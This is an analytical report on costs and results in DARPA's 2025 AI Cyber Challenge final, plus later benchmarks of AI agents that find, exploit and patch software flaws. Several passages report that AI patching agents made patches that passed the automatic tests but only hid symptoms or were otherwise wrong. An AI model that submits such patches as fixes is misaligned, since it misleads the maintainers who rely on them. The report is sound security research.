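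Team Atlanta also set its own limit of 30 minutes for Atlantis to patch each flaw, because dozens of challenges could be running at once. This was too short for one flaw in Wireshark, the largest code base in the final. Zhang and colleagues showed that one of the team's patching agents could repair the flaw under laboratory conditions, but in the final, building Wireshark took up most of the half hour. Atlantis had to rebuild the program to test a patch, which left little time for a second attempt if the first failed. A single build took Zhang and colleagues nearly eight minutes on a test machine with 128 cores, so even that machine could have completed only three full builds within the limit. More LLM credit would not have helped with this flaw, but faster build machines might have.

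Trail of Bits saved money on each query by using mid-priced models in its system, Buttercup. At hypothetical prices of 5 cents per query for such a model and 50 cents for an expensive one, the average LLM allowance for one challenge would pay for about 19,000 of the cheaper queries or 1,900 of the expensive ones. The saving is real only if the cheaper model gives a usable answer often enough. Even so, Buttercup was one of the two systems that spent the most on queries, according to Trail of Bits (2025).

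When Lacrosse wrote a patch, it started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one if the cheap one failed. To decide whether a suspicious piece of code was a real flaw, Theori's system could read the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which used fewer tokens than having the model write out its reasoning.

The Azure budget mattered much more to 42-b3yond-6ug than the LLM credit because the team relied mainly on fuzzing. Shellphish also fuzzed heavily but used models to supply its fuzzer with the formats of complicated inputs. One component, Grammar Guy, had a model write rules for valid inputs, such as database queries, and then improve the rules based on which parts of the program the resulting inputs reached. Grammar Guy used a sizable part of the team's LLM budget, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025).

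### What equal dollars equalize

Equal budgets gave teams equal purchasing power at list prices, but not equal amounts of computing. One team might buy thousands of short answers from a cheap model, and another a few hundred long ones from an expensive model. There is no obvious way to equalize the work itself, since giving every team the same number of queries or tokens would favor whoever used the best model.

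Money is a reasonable common unit because a real defender also has to choose between a cheap model and a good one. Unlike an allotment of 64 nodes per team, it also fits the definition of the offense-defense balance as a ratio of spending. But the companies that supply the models set the prices and can change them at any time. The final ranked designs at one week's prices, and a system that was a good use of $50,000 in June 2025 might be a poor use of it after one company halved its prices.

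The separate budgets also favored some designs. A team that relied on fuzzing could spend up to $85,000 on its main method, while one that relied on commercial models could spend only $50,000. If DARPA had given each team a single budget of $135,000, the model-heavy team could have moved money from Azure to model queries, though whether it would have wanted to depends on how much it actually spent.

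The budgets also did not cover most of the preparation before the event. DARPA awarded $1 million each to up to seven small businesses before the semifinal, and Trail of Bits was one of the winners. Team Atlanta recalls that Georgia Tech and Samsung, whose staff formed much of the team, were not eligible. Members from the security company Zellic left the team to compete for that money. DARPA promised teams equal access to its partner companies' resources with or without a small-business prize, but that did not make up for the $1 million difference.

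Each of the seven finalists then received $2 million for reaching the final. A team that spent its entire prize on its system would have had, with the $250,000 of development help, nearly 17 times the budget for the scored round. Teams presumably spent much of this money on people, whose numbers DARPA did not limit. Team Atlanta prepared more than 50 practice challenges and ran four full trials of its own in addition to DARPA's three practice rounds.

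Teams could also use the results of earlier computing. Before the contest, five of the seven collected fuzzing inputs from public sources, and their systems matched these to the new challenges. An input that had taken someone else's fuzzer a week to find used none of a team's budget in the final. The advantage is fair, since a real defender can use public inputs too, but $135,000 therefore understates the computing behind the results.

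Nobody can isolate the effect of a larger development budget, because there were only seven teams and they also differed in staff, experience and design. Team Atlanta won without the small-business prize, but it had the backing of a large company and a university. Trail of Bits, which had received the prize, came second.

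## What spending and scores showed in the 2025 final

Team Atlanta won the 2025 final with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place. It also spent the most on both Azure machines and language models. No team used up either budget. The spending and scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last column shows the ratio of the two. "Fuzzing Brain" is short for all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain.

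| Team | Azure | LLM queries | Total | Score | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 392.8 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 219.4 | $181 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 210.7 | $151 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 153.7 | $491 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 135.9 | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 105.0 | $379 |
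| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 9.6 | $813 |

Together the teams spent about $356,000 of the $945,000 available, or 38%. They used just under half of the Azure money and less than a quarter of the LLM credit. Program manager Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give a slightly higher total of $359,000.

The Azure cap may still have limited Team Atlanta, which left 13% of its Azure budget unspent, because a cautious team might keep that much in reserve. The cap is less likely to have affected Fuzzing Brain, which used 74% of its Azure budget, and very unlikely to have affected Trail of Bits, Theori or Lacrosse, which each used less than a quarter.

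The LLM credit probably didn't limit any team in the final. Team Atlanta left 41% of its credit unspent, although it had budgeted all of it. It spent $20,000 of the $21,900 planned for Anthropic's models, but only $6,600 of the $20,100 planned for OpenAI's. The organizers' list of Team Atlanta's three most-used models nevertheless contains only OpenAI models because, as Team Atlanta points out, the list ranks models by number of requests, not by cost.

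### Model spending and the ranking

The order of the teams by LLM spending is almost the same as their order by score. Only Theori and Fuzzing Brain trade places. A rank correlation puts a number on this kind of agreement. It is 1 when two orderings match exactly, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With n teams, and d as the difference between a team's two ranks, the formula is:

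rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Ranking teams by LLM spending and by score gives the same order except for two teams, whose ranks each differ by one place. The squared differences therefore sum to 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/336, or 0.96. The same calculation can be applied to the points teams earned for proofs and for patches.

| | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches |
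|---|---|---|---|
| LLM spending | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Azure spending | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Total spending | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Only 7 of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven teams give a correlation of at least 0.96 between LLM spending and score, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The Azure correlation of 0.43 is much weaker, and about one in six orderings would equal or exceed it. It also depends entirely on the first and last teams. Among the five in between, the correlation between Azure spending and score is −0.6, so the teams that spent more on machines tended to finish lower.

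Trail of Bits concluded from the top teams' spending that language models were "money well-spent." That may be true, but the correlation between spending and scores doesn't establish it, because several other things would produce the same pattern.

A system's success can increase its LLM spending. Most systems started writing a patch only after they had a proof, and writing patches took many model queries, so a system that found more flaws had more reason to query a model. This may be why LLM spending correlates much more strongly with points for patches than with points for proofs.

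Breakdowns can also lower both numbers, because a system that crashes stops earning points and sending queries. Lacrosse is last in every column of the spending table mainly because it broke down early. Rented machines, however, can keep costing money after their software stops doing anything useful, which would weaken the link between Azure spending and score.

The teams differed in skill, staff and design as well as in spending, and seven teams are too few to separate these influences. One software bug can noticeably change the correlation between LLM spending and score. The team 42-b3yond-6ug spent $1,100 on models and earned 70.1 points for proofs, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6. It earned 14.2 points for patches, mostly because of a bug in how it submitted them. If the bug had not happened and the team had earned patch and bundle points in the same proportion to its proof points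 as Shellphish did, it would have scored about 196 and finished fourth. The correlation would then have dropped from 0.96 to 0.82.

Cost per point has similar problems. Theori and Trail of Bits look the most efficient, but both stopped scoring around the middle of the contest, so nobody knows whether further points would have cost them the same.

### Breakdowns and inaccurate patches

The organizers released the challenge projects in seven phases over the 143 hours, and only some of the systems worked through all seven. Trail of Bits's Buttercup stopped gaining ground after the third phase and Theori's system after the fourth, although both had been competitive until then. Lacrosse contributed only in the early phases. Team Atlanta kept scoring throughout and built most of its lead from the third phase on. Zhang and colleagues judge that stability accounts for most of the differences in score.

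Buttercup's early stop may help explain why it used only $21,100 of its $50,000 LLM credit. If it spent that money at a steady rate over the first three phases, and the phases were about equal in size, running through all seven would have cost $49,200. The estimate is crude, but Buttercup might have reached the limit if it had kept working. No team exhausted its budget, partly because some systems broke.

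Most of the systems that kept running also had faults. Shellphish reported that it had misconfigured its LLM budget, so the $2,900 it spent may not have been a deliberate choice. Team Atlanta's system failed silently on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, sending only signals that it was still switched on.

The rules may have contributed to the bug at 42-b3yond-6ug. DARPA counted redundant patches as errors but let teams submit redundant proofs without penalty. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025) writes that the final version of this rule arrived after the third practice round. The team then built two new components to test patches against each other and choose which to submit. It finished them very close to the deadline, which made testing them "a nightmare." It is unclear whether the bug was in these components, but they handled the step that failed.

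Penalties for inaccurate submissions decided second place. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits 220. Theori lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Theori finished 8.7 points behind and won $1.5 million less in prize money. Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5 points to the same penalties but would have finished fourth without them.

| Team | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Share of patches that were correct |
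|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 79% |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 33% |

Theori took more risks than most teams. According to a Trail of Bits article written before the results, it was willing to submit up to two patches for unproven flaws for every patch backed by a proof. Team Atlanta's software could also write patches without proofs, but the team switched this off. These speculative patches may not be the main reason for Theori's low accuracy, though. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the bad submissions from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two challenges, and they suspect that the systems generated patches in parallel without checking well enough for duplicates.

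The bursts reduced Theori's penalty because DARPA applied its accuracy formula to each challenge separately. Errors concentrated on a few challenges didn't lower Theori's scores on the others. Team Atlanta put Theori's overall accuracy of 44.4% into the formula and got a multiplier of 0.904, which would have meant a loss of almost 22 points. Theori lost 16.3.

### Disk space, memory and build time

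A full disk most likely caused the two leaders' breakdowns. One of the third phase's challenges was a version of Wireshark with 47 harnesses. Each harness compiled to a file of about 20.9 GB, so a system that built them all needed almost a terabyte. Zhang and colleagues think this challenge probably crashed both Buttercup and Theori's system, or at least started the trouble, but they could not confirm it because teams chose which records to send to the organizers. They also found that Theori's system was still sending model queries about first-phase projects during the third phase, so it had apparently failed to clean up after finished work.

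If that explanation is right, a lack of disk space held the systems back, but DARPA's budget did not cause the shortage. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per gigabyte per month, a terabyte of cloud storage costs $100 a month. Trail of Bits had $66,500 left to spend on Azure and Theori had $64,700, enough to buy the space many times over. But their systems could not detect that they needed more space, and no person was allowed to step in.

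Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory, crashed and never recovered. Afterward, the system produced only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. The team had more than $77,000 of Azure money to pay for a bigger machine, which might have delayed the crash, but a second scheduler that could take over would have been a more reliable fix.

Build time also limited patching, and this limit was harder to overcome by spending more. A system has to rebuild the software to test a patch. Team Atlanta found that checking one patch for nginx, a web server, took more than ten minutes, so it limited the number of its patching agents. Team Atlanta and Shellphish both saved the results of earlier builds to speed up later ones.

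More machines could even make things worse if the rest of the system couldn't keep up with the extra fuzzing. In the first practice round, 42-b3yond-6ug's fuzzers produced crashes faster than the rest of the system could sort them. They also saved so many inputs that packing and unpacking the collection took too long, and some of the fuzzers stopped working. The team wrote a program to thin out the collection, but it was too slow in the second round. lkmidas recalls that the team also hit the model companies' rate limits in that round and had to limit how many copies of its patching component ran at once.

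Some failures were unrelated to resources. One flaw in systemd, a core part of most Linux systems, crashed the program only the second time it processed the input. The organizers ran each proof 100 times, but systems that checked their proofs only once discarded valid ones. Another flaw, in a video decoder, was visible only with a particular error detector switched on, and only Trail of Bits handled it correctly.

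The organizers had also planted six flaws behind a single harness in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. Four made the program run too long and two made it use too much memory. A fuzzer that reached the easiest flaw kept triggering it and could not get past it to the deeper ones. Ten times as many copies would have got stuck at the same flaw. A system could have got further by temporarily patching the easy flaw and continuing the search, but none tried this.

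### What simple tools did in the laboratory

A failure in the final could mean that a flaw was too hard or that the system had broken. To tell which, Zhang and colleagues later tried simpler tools on the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted or already knew about.

They searched for flaws with plain parallel fuzzing and no language model. They ran the fuzzer three times on each harness that contained a flaw, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per run, and counted a flaw as found if any run found it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, or 54%, in 8,906 processor-hours, about three quarters of the computing that one team's rack supplied during the 2016 final. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Triggering a Java flaw often requires input with a particular meaning, such as a valid XML document, which random changes rarely produce.

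They tried two language-model agents for patching. One was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool.

| | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic test | 57 | 53 |
| Flaws with a patch that experts also accepted | 31 | 33 |
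| Cost of model queries | $222 | $120 |
| Model cost per flaw repaired | $7 | $4 |

Together, the agents repaired 36 flaws. These costs are tiny compared with the $78,800 that the seven teams spent on models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied such techniques would have finished in the top three. That seems plausible, since 34 proofs would have equaled Theori's total and only Team Atlanta had more than 20 correct patches.

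The laboratory tools had large advantages, however. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to contain a flaw, and it stopped once it had found every planted flaw there. Competitors had to search every harness. Counting each harness once for every challenge project that included it gives roughly 780 searches. At 16 cores for six hours each, one complete pass would take about 75,000 processor-hours, 25 times as much as one laboratory run. At an illustrative 5 cents per processor-hour, this would cost $3,700, or only 4% of the Azure budget, so every team could have paid for it.

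The patching agents had a bigger advantage. The researchers gave them a working proof of every flaw, including flaws that no competing system had managed to trigger. Each agent also got up to nine attempts at each flaw, in three runs of up to three patches. Neither agent had to share machines with dozens of other jobs, sort out duplicates or keep running for six days. Experts then spent a week per agent checking the patches by hand. At any normal salary, that work cost far more than the queries.

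Their checks were necessary because 46% of the flaws that MultiRetrieval appeared to have fixed, and 38% of those that Claude Code appeared to have fixed, still lacked a correct repair. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by adding an arbitrary limit to an endless loop. Another fixed a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colors along edges. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits did better in the final, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong, but that still left many bad patches for developers to catch.

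Together, the competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing had missed, probably mainly because they used language models. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain mostly used basic fuzzing with models added, and each found several of these flaws. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that consisted of a change to a code base, where a model could read the change and work out what input would reach it. Others required the system to get past a text pattern or a compression step. The competitors also repaired 16 flaws that neither agent could, but failed on 9 that at least one agent had repaired.

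### What DARPA's $152 paid for

DARPA announced that the average cost "per competition task" was about $152. It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define a task as one success of any kind, rather than one challenge project. A success could be a proof, a patch, a judgment on another tool's warning, or a bundle that links them.

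A total of $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures, which exclude duplicates, imply only about 430 correct submissions: 203 proofs, 99 patches, 91 bundles and about 40 judgments on warnings. DARPA didn't publish the count behind its average, but duplicates are the obvious explanation for the difference. Repeated proofs of one flaw from Lacrosse's crashed system could account for more than half of the 2,360. They seem to have roughly halved the average, which would otherwise have been about $310.

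| What the $359,000 is divided by | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as DARPA counted them | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submissions without duplicates | about 430 | $830 |
| One team's work on one challenge project | 371 | $970 |
| Distinct planted flaws found | 54 | $6,600 |
| Distinct planted flaws patched | 43 | $8,300 |

A bug bounty normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, so $6,600 is a fairer figure to compare with bounties than $152. But it overstates what a single user would pay, because it includes spending by seven systems that often found the same flaws. Theori spent about $1,600 for each flaw it patched correctly, the least of any team. Trail of Bits spent about $2,100 and Team Atlanta about $3,300.

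These figures cover only the cost of running the systems on software that the organizers had prepared, with harnesses already written for all the scored projects. They exclude the cost of building the systems, for which each finalist had received $2 million, and the time a maintainer would need to review the patches. Even so, a few thousand dollars for a correct patch is cheap compared with the larger bounties.

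### Reconciling the counts of flaws

DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63, the number Zhang and colleagues use. The systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Older accounts, including Carney's slides, give 77% and 61% because they divide the same counts by 70.

The 68% is a share of all 63 vulnerabilities, although DARPA's corrected announcement still describes it as a share of those the systems identified. The systems patched 43 vulnerabilities, which is 80% of the 54 they found.

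The laboratory results agree with these totals. The systems found 54 flaws, including 22 that the fuzzer missed, so they must have found 32 of the 34 that it caught. They patched 27 of the 36 flaws that the agents could repair and 16 others, for a total of 43.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. On the day of the results, DARPA reported 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. Neither source explains the difference, but confirming that a flaw is real and new takes time, so the later count is probably more complete. The 63 flaws counted as planted also include a few real ones that the organizers found while preparing the challenges.

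Individual teams' totals usually mix the two kinds. For example, All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain reports 28 vulnerabilities, 6 of them previously unknown. Adding up such totals, or dividing them by 63, gives wrong answers.

### What finding 54 of 63 flaws says about defense

The result is good evidence that automated defense works on real software. Without human help, the systems proved most of the planted flaws and repaired two thirds of them within hours of receiving millions of lines of code. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. The average time to a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes.

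The improvement had several causes, though. Teams in the final had much more money and time, better models and another year of development, and they no longer had to prove a flaw before earning points for patching it. The flaws were also different, so the rise from 37% to 86% doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The percentages also depend on which flaws the organizers planted. They made most of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and the network proxy shadowsocks easy to find because they wanted to use those projects to test patching and the handling of duplicates. The same seven systems would have found a smaller share of harder flaws.

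The total of 54 combines the results of seven systems. Team Atlanta, the winner, proved 43 flaws and patched 31, and those figures probably include some real flaws as well as planted ones. Its system alone therefore patched fewer than half of the planted flaws.

The final had no attackers, so the 86% is not the rate at which defenders beat attackers, and there was no attack spending to compare with the teams' $356,000.

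Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model gives a rough idea of what an attacker might have gained. Suppose an attacker found 54 of the 63 flaws and a defender patched 43. If their finds were unrelated, the attacker could expect to find about 17 of the 20 flaws the defender had left open (54 × 20/63). If the attacker ran the same seven systems, it would find the same 54 flaws, at least 11 of them still unpatched. The overlap helps the defender, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted, but an attacker may need only one exploitable flaw.

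## Later evidence from varied budgets and real patching

Each of DARPA's finals ran at a single budget, so neither could show how doubling the budget would have changed the results. Other researchers have varied the budget, and the clearest results for fuzzing appeared between the two contests.

### What more machines buy a fuzzer

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analyzed more than four processor-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. They used two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, and every 2016 finalist had run AFL. Böhme and Falk call their two main conclusions empirical laws.

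Finding the same flaws faster takes proportionally more machines. On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

Finding more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If two machines find one more flaw in a day than a single machine does, finding two more might take four machines, three more might take eight, and ten more might take 1,024.

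The computing power needed grows because some flaws are much harder to hit than others. In all 20 runs, a single machine found one program's flaw within 20 seconds. Flaws in two other programs never turned up in that time, even with the equivalent of a thousand machines. A fuzzer soon finds the flaws that many inputs trigger, then must search for rarer and rarer inputs.

Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines rather than running them, by recording when each discovery happened in long runs and dividing those times by the number of machines. The proportional law is therefore close to an assumption. The exponential law is a finding about how discoveries become rarer over time, and it is optimistic because the calculation ignores the overhead of coordinating machines. Mechanical Phish in 2016 and 42-b3yond-6ug in 2025 both had trouble with that coordination.

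Results also varied by program. On Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the XML library libxml2, coverage rose slowly for a long time and then suddenly sped up, so a fuzzer that seems stuck may still be making progress.

### What the exponential cost means for a defender

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google can no longer find flaws with 25,000 machines, so it rents 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five more critical flaws. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 100 times as many machines as Google rented, or 250 million, to find another five in a month, and might find fewer.

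Their model of a simple fuzzer makes it possible to work out the spending ratio that an equal-budget contest cannot reveal. Let p be the chance that one random input triggers a particular flaw. The expected number of different flaws found after n inputs, S(n), is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over all flaws. Now suppose a defender tries D inputs and fixes everything it finds, while an attacker separately tries A inputs. The attacker gains a zero day when the defender has missed a flaw, which has probability (1 − p)ᴰ, and the attacker hits it, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴬ. Multiplying these and adding up over all flaws gives:

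attacker's expected zero days = S(D + A) − S(D)

The attacker can expect to find as many zero days as the defender would have found by continuing the search with the attacker's budget. If each doubling of the budget adds b flaws, the expected number is b × log₂(1 + A/D), where A is the attacker's budget and D is the defender's. In the Google example, a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings, yielded five flaws, so b is about 0.75.

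| Defense spending per unit of attack spending | Attacker's expected zero days |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

On these figures, a defender can hold the attacker to an average of one zero day by spending about 66 cents for each dollar the attacker spends. Holding the average to a tenth of a zero day takes about $10 for each attacker dollar, roughly 15 times as much.

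Böhme and Falk say an attacker with twice the defender's machines has at most a 15% chance of finding a critical flaw. That looks too low, since their example implies 0.75 flaws for each doubling.

The calculation also doesn't account for flaws eventually running out, the possibility that an attacker has a different tool that finds different flaws, or real fuzzers learning from their earlier inputs. Its most doubtful assumption is that the defender fixes every flaw at once.

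### Whether language models change the pattern

Language models make some rare flaws much easier to find, as the 2025 final suggested. But spending more on a model seems to bring diminishing returns, much as adding machines does.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how token budgets affect success on AISI's private cyber tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the tokens used per attempt raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks.

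At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per run, and its most expensive challenges cost nearly $100.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens, or about $250 per attempt at the same average price. The cost grows exponentially, but it starts so low that a serious attacker could afford several more doublings, unlike a fuzzing operation that already has 2.5 million machines.

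Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect in terms of task length, meaning the time a skilled person would need. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks of about two hours 80% of the time. With 50 million, 20 times as many, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours, or about seven times as long. One exercise would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

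Newer models also gained more from a large budget than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A contest with a low cap would therefore understate both how capable attackers are and how quickly they are improving.

On a set of health-care questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. An agent can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but it is harder to tell whether a patch is right.

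### Patching with $5 and with $25

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the top three AIxCC systems, rerun with newer models, and eight setups of general-purpose coding agents on 213 flaws from real C and C++ projects. Each agent received a proof of the flaw and up to $5 to write a patch. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, could spend $20 because its four parts ran separately and could not share a budget.

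The researchers designed the benchmark so that models could not easily pass it with shortcuts. They chose flaws whose cause was not in any of the functions listed in the crash report. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a model could not just repeat the published fix. On an older benchmark without these changes, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the original developers' patches.

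A patch counted as correct only if it stopped other inputs that triggered the same flaw and passed the project's tests. The patched program also had to give the same output on harmless inputs as the program with a correct reference patch.

| Agent | Model | Stopped the original crash | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
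| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | Both | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% |

The general-purpose agents did better than the contest systems, even though Atlantis had four times the budget. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the contest systems' designs, which had helped the weaker models of 2025 but limited the models of 2026. For example, one of Atlantis's patching agents could change only a single function. Buttercup failed to find the relevant code in 23.5% of the tasks, and RoboDuck gave up whenever a patch would not apply.

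The researchers then raised the cap to $25 for three of the general-purpose agents. Codex improved from 59.2% to 61.5% by $15 and did not improve further. Claude Code improved by 1.4 points and an agent using Google's Gemini by 2.3. At $25, no agent hit the cap on more than 1.4% of the tasks, yet all 11 setups failed on 67 of the 213 flaws.

Five times the money added about two points to patching, while a fivefold increase in tokens let AISI's agents solve another 8% of their attack tasks. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the models and tasks were different. A plausible reason for the gap is that a patching agent treats the task as finished once it has stopped the crash and leaves the rest of its budget unspent, while an attacking agent can detect that it has not broken in and keeps trying.

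If this holds more widely, giving both sides larger budgets would help attackers more than it would help defenders write patches. It is still unclear which side would gain overall, because defenders can also spend the money on searching for flaws.

All the runs together cost about $6,500, or roughly $6 for each patch that passed every check. But when the researchers reviewed passing patches by hand, they found that about 7% of those from Codex and Atlantis had only partly fixed the underlying cause.

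A team can also spend extra money on several agents and choose the best patch. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested this on the 63 flaws from the AIxCC final. Ten agent setups, using versions available in February 2026, each tried to patch every flaw. The best correctly repaired about 45 and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model. Results depended more on the model than on the software around it.

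The team then gave another agent the patches that had passed the automatic tests and asked it to choose one for each flaw. With three candidates, this approach generally matched or beat the best single agent. Adding more candidates did not reliably improve the results, but the cost rose in proportion to their number.

The selection step was useful because 20% to 40% of the passing patches were wrong, which Team Atlanta found by reviewing all 630 patches by hand. The most common mistake was changing the program's normal behavior. Other wrong patches hid the symptom, such as by enlarging a buffer when the real problem was an off-by-one error in a length calculation.

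A design that uses fewer tokens can still be the better choice on a tight budget. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 19 Java flaws from AIxCC. Claude Code repaired 16, while the best specialized design repaired 13 but used far fewer tokens. The study counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, so the true number of repairs may be lower for both.

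### Attack and defense priced on the same flaws

All these experiments measured one side at a time. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides on the same software. This is not the group that analyzed the AIxCC final. The benchmark used 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. Eight agents got up to three attempts at each of three tasks.

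- **Detect.** The agent gets no hint and must find a flaw and write an exploit for it. Success means that the exploit causes damage the researchers check for, or that it works on the current version but fails once they have fixed one of the known flaws.
- **Exploit.** The agent gets a description of the flaw and must write an exploit that works on the current version and fails on the fixed one.
- **Patch.** The agent gets a description of the flaw and must change the code so that the researchers' exploit fails and the system still passes its tests.

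The table shows success rates for the last two tasks and the token cost per success, which is calculated by treating the published costs as totals for all 40 flaws. The costs for Claude Code and Codex are estimates. The researchers built the simple "custom" agents themselves.

| Agent | Exploit success | Patch success | Cost per exploit | Cost per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% | $1.74 | $2.34 |
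| Codex, o3-high | 47.5% | 90.0% | $1.79 | $1.25 |
| Codex, o4-mini | 32.5% | 90.0% | $1.15 | $0.58 |
| Custom, o3-high | 37.5% | 35.0% | $13.07 | $21.29 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 50.0% | $0.23 | $1.45 |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 | 40.0% | 45.0% | $0.63 | $2.06 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 | 67.5% | 60.0% | $2.33 | $2.75 |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 50.0% | $1.33 | $2.25 |

Five of the eight agents had a higher success rate on defense than on attack, but six had a lower cost per success on attack. Claude Code is in both groups, since it patched more flaws than it exploited but cost more per patch than per exploit.

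How patching compares with exploiting also depends on the agent's tools. The three commercial agents were much better at patching than at exploiting, while the custom agents were about equally good at both. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the commercial products come with code-editing tools, which help with patching but not necessarily with exploiting. The two Codex agents also refused to continue for safety reasons in 14.1% and 11.2% of cases, but a real attacker would look for a model that didn't refuse.

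BountyBench's patch test was fairly easy to pass because it used only one exploit per flaw. In PatchBench, checking only the original crash inflated success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. If the same factor applied to BountyBench, the patch success rate of Codex with o3-high would fall from 90% to 49%, close to its 47.5% success rate for exploits. This estimate is rough because the two benchmarks used different kinds of flaws and BountyBench also checked that the patched systems still worked.

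Detection was much harder than either of the other tasks. Codex with o3-high did best, detecting 5 of the 40 flaws at a token cost of about $25 each. An exploit for a flaw it had been told about cost the same agent $1.79. Searching for flaws was the expensive part. Attackers and defenders both have to do it, so, as in the 2016 final, it is not obvious which side to charge.

The bounty values cannot settle the question. The same agent wrote patches worth $14,152 in bounties and detected flaws worth $3,720, but Zhang, Ji and colleagues put no dollar value on exploits because the harm they cause is hard to price. Their totals of $69,508 for patches and $9,700 for detection also count the same bounty once for each agent that earned it.

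### Atlantis with $50 per project

The AIxCC finalists released their systems as open source, but most people could not easily run them. Atlantis needed more than 20 machines on Azure and 42 terabytes of storage, and DARPA's contest environment no longer existed. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that runs such systems on a single computer. Its developers, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, spent about nine person-days adapting three of Atlantis's bug-finding modules and adding a patching agent.

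They then ran Atlantis on eight real open-source projects, ranging from 3,000 lines of code to almost 2 million. Each run had 16 processor cores, 24 hours and $50 for model queries. In the 2025 final, the full system spent an average of about $555 on queries for each challenge project.

The smaller version found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them severe. If each project had one run, the queries cost at most $400. At an illustrative 5 cents per core-hour, computing would have added about $150, for a total of at most about $550, or $55 per flaw.

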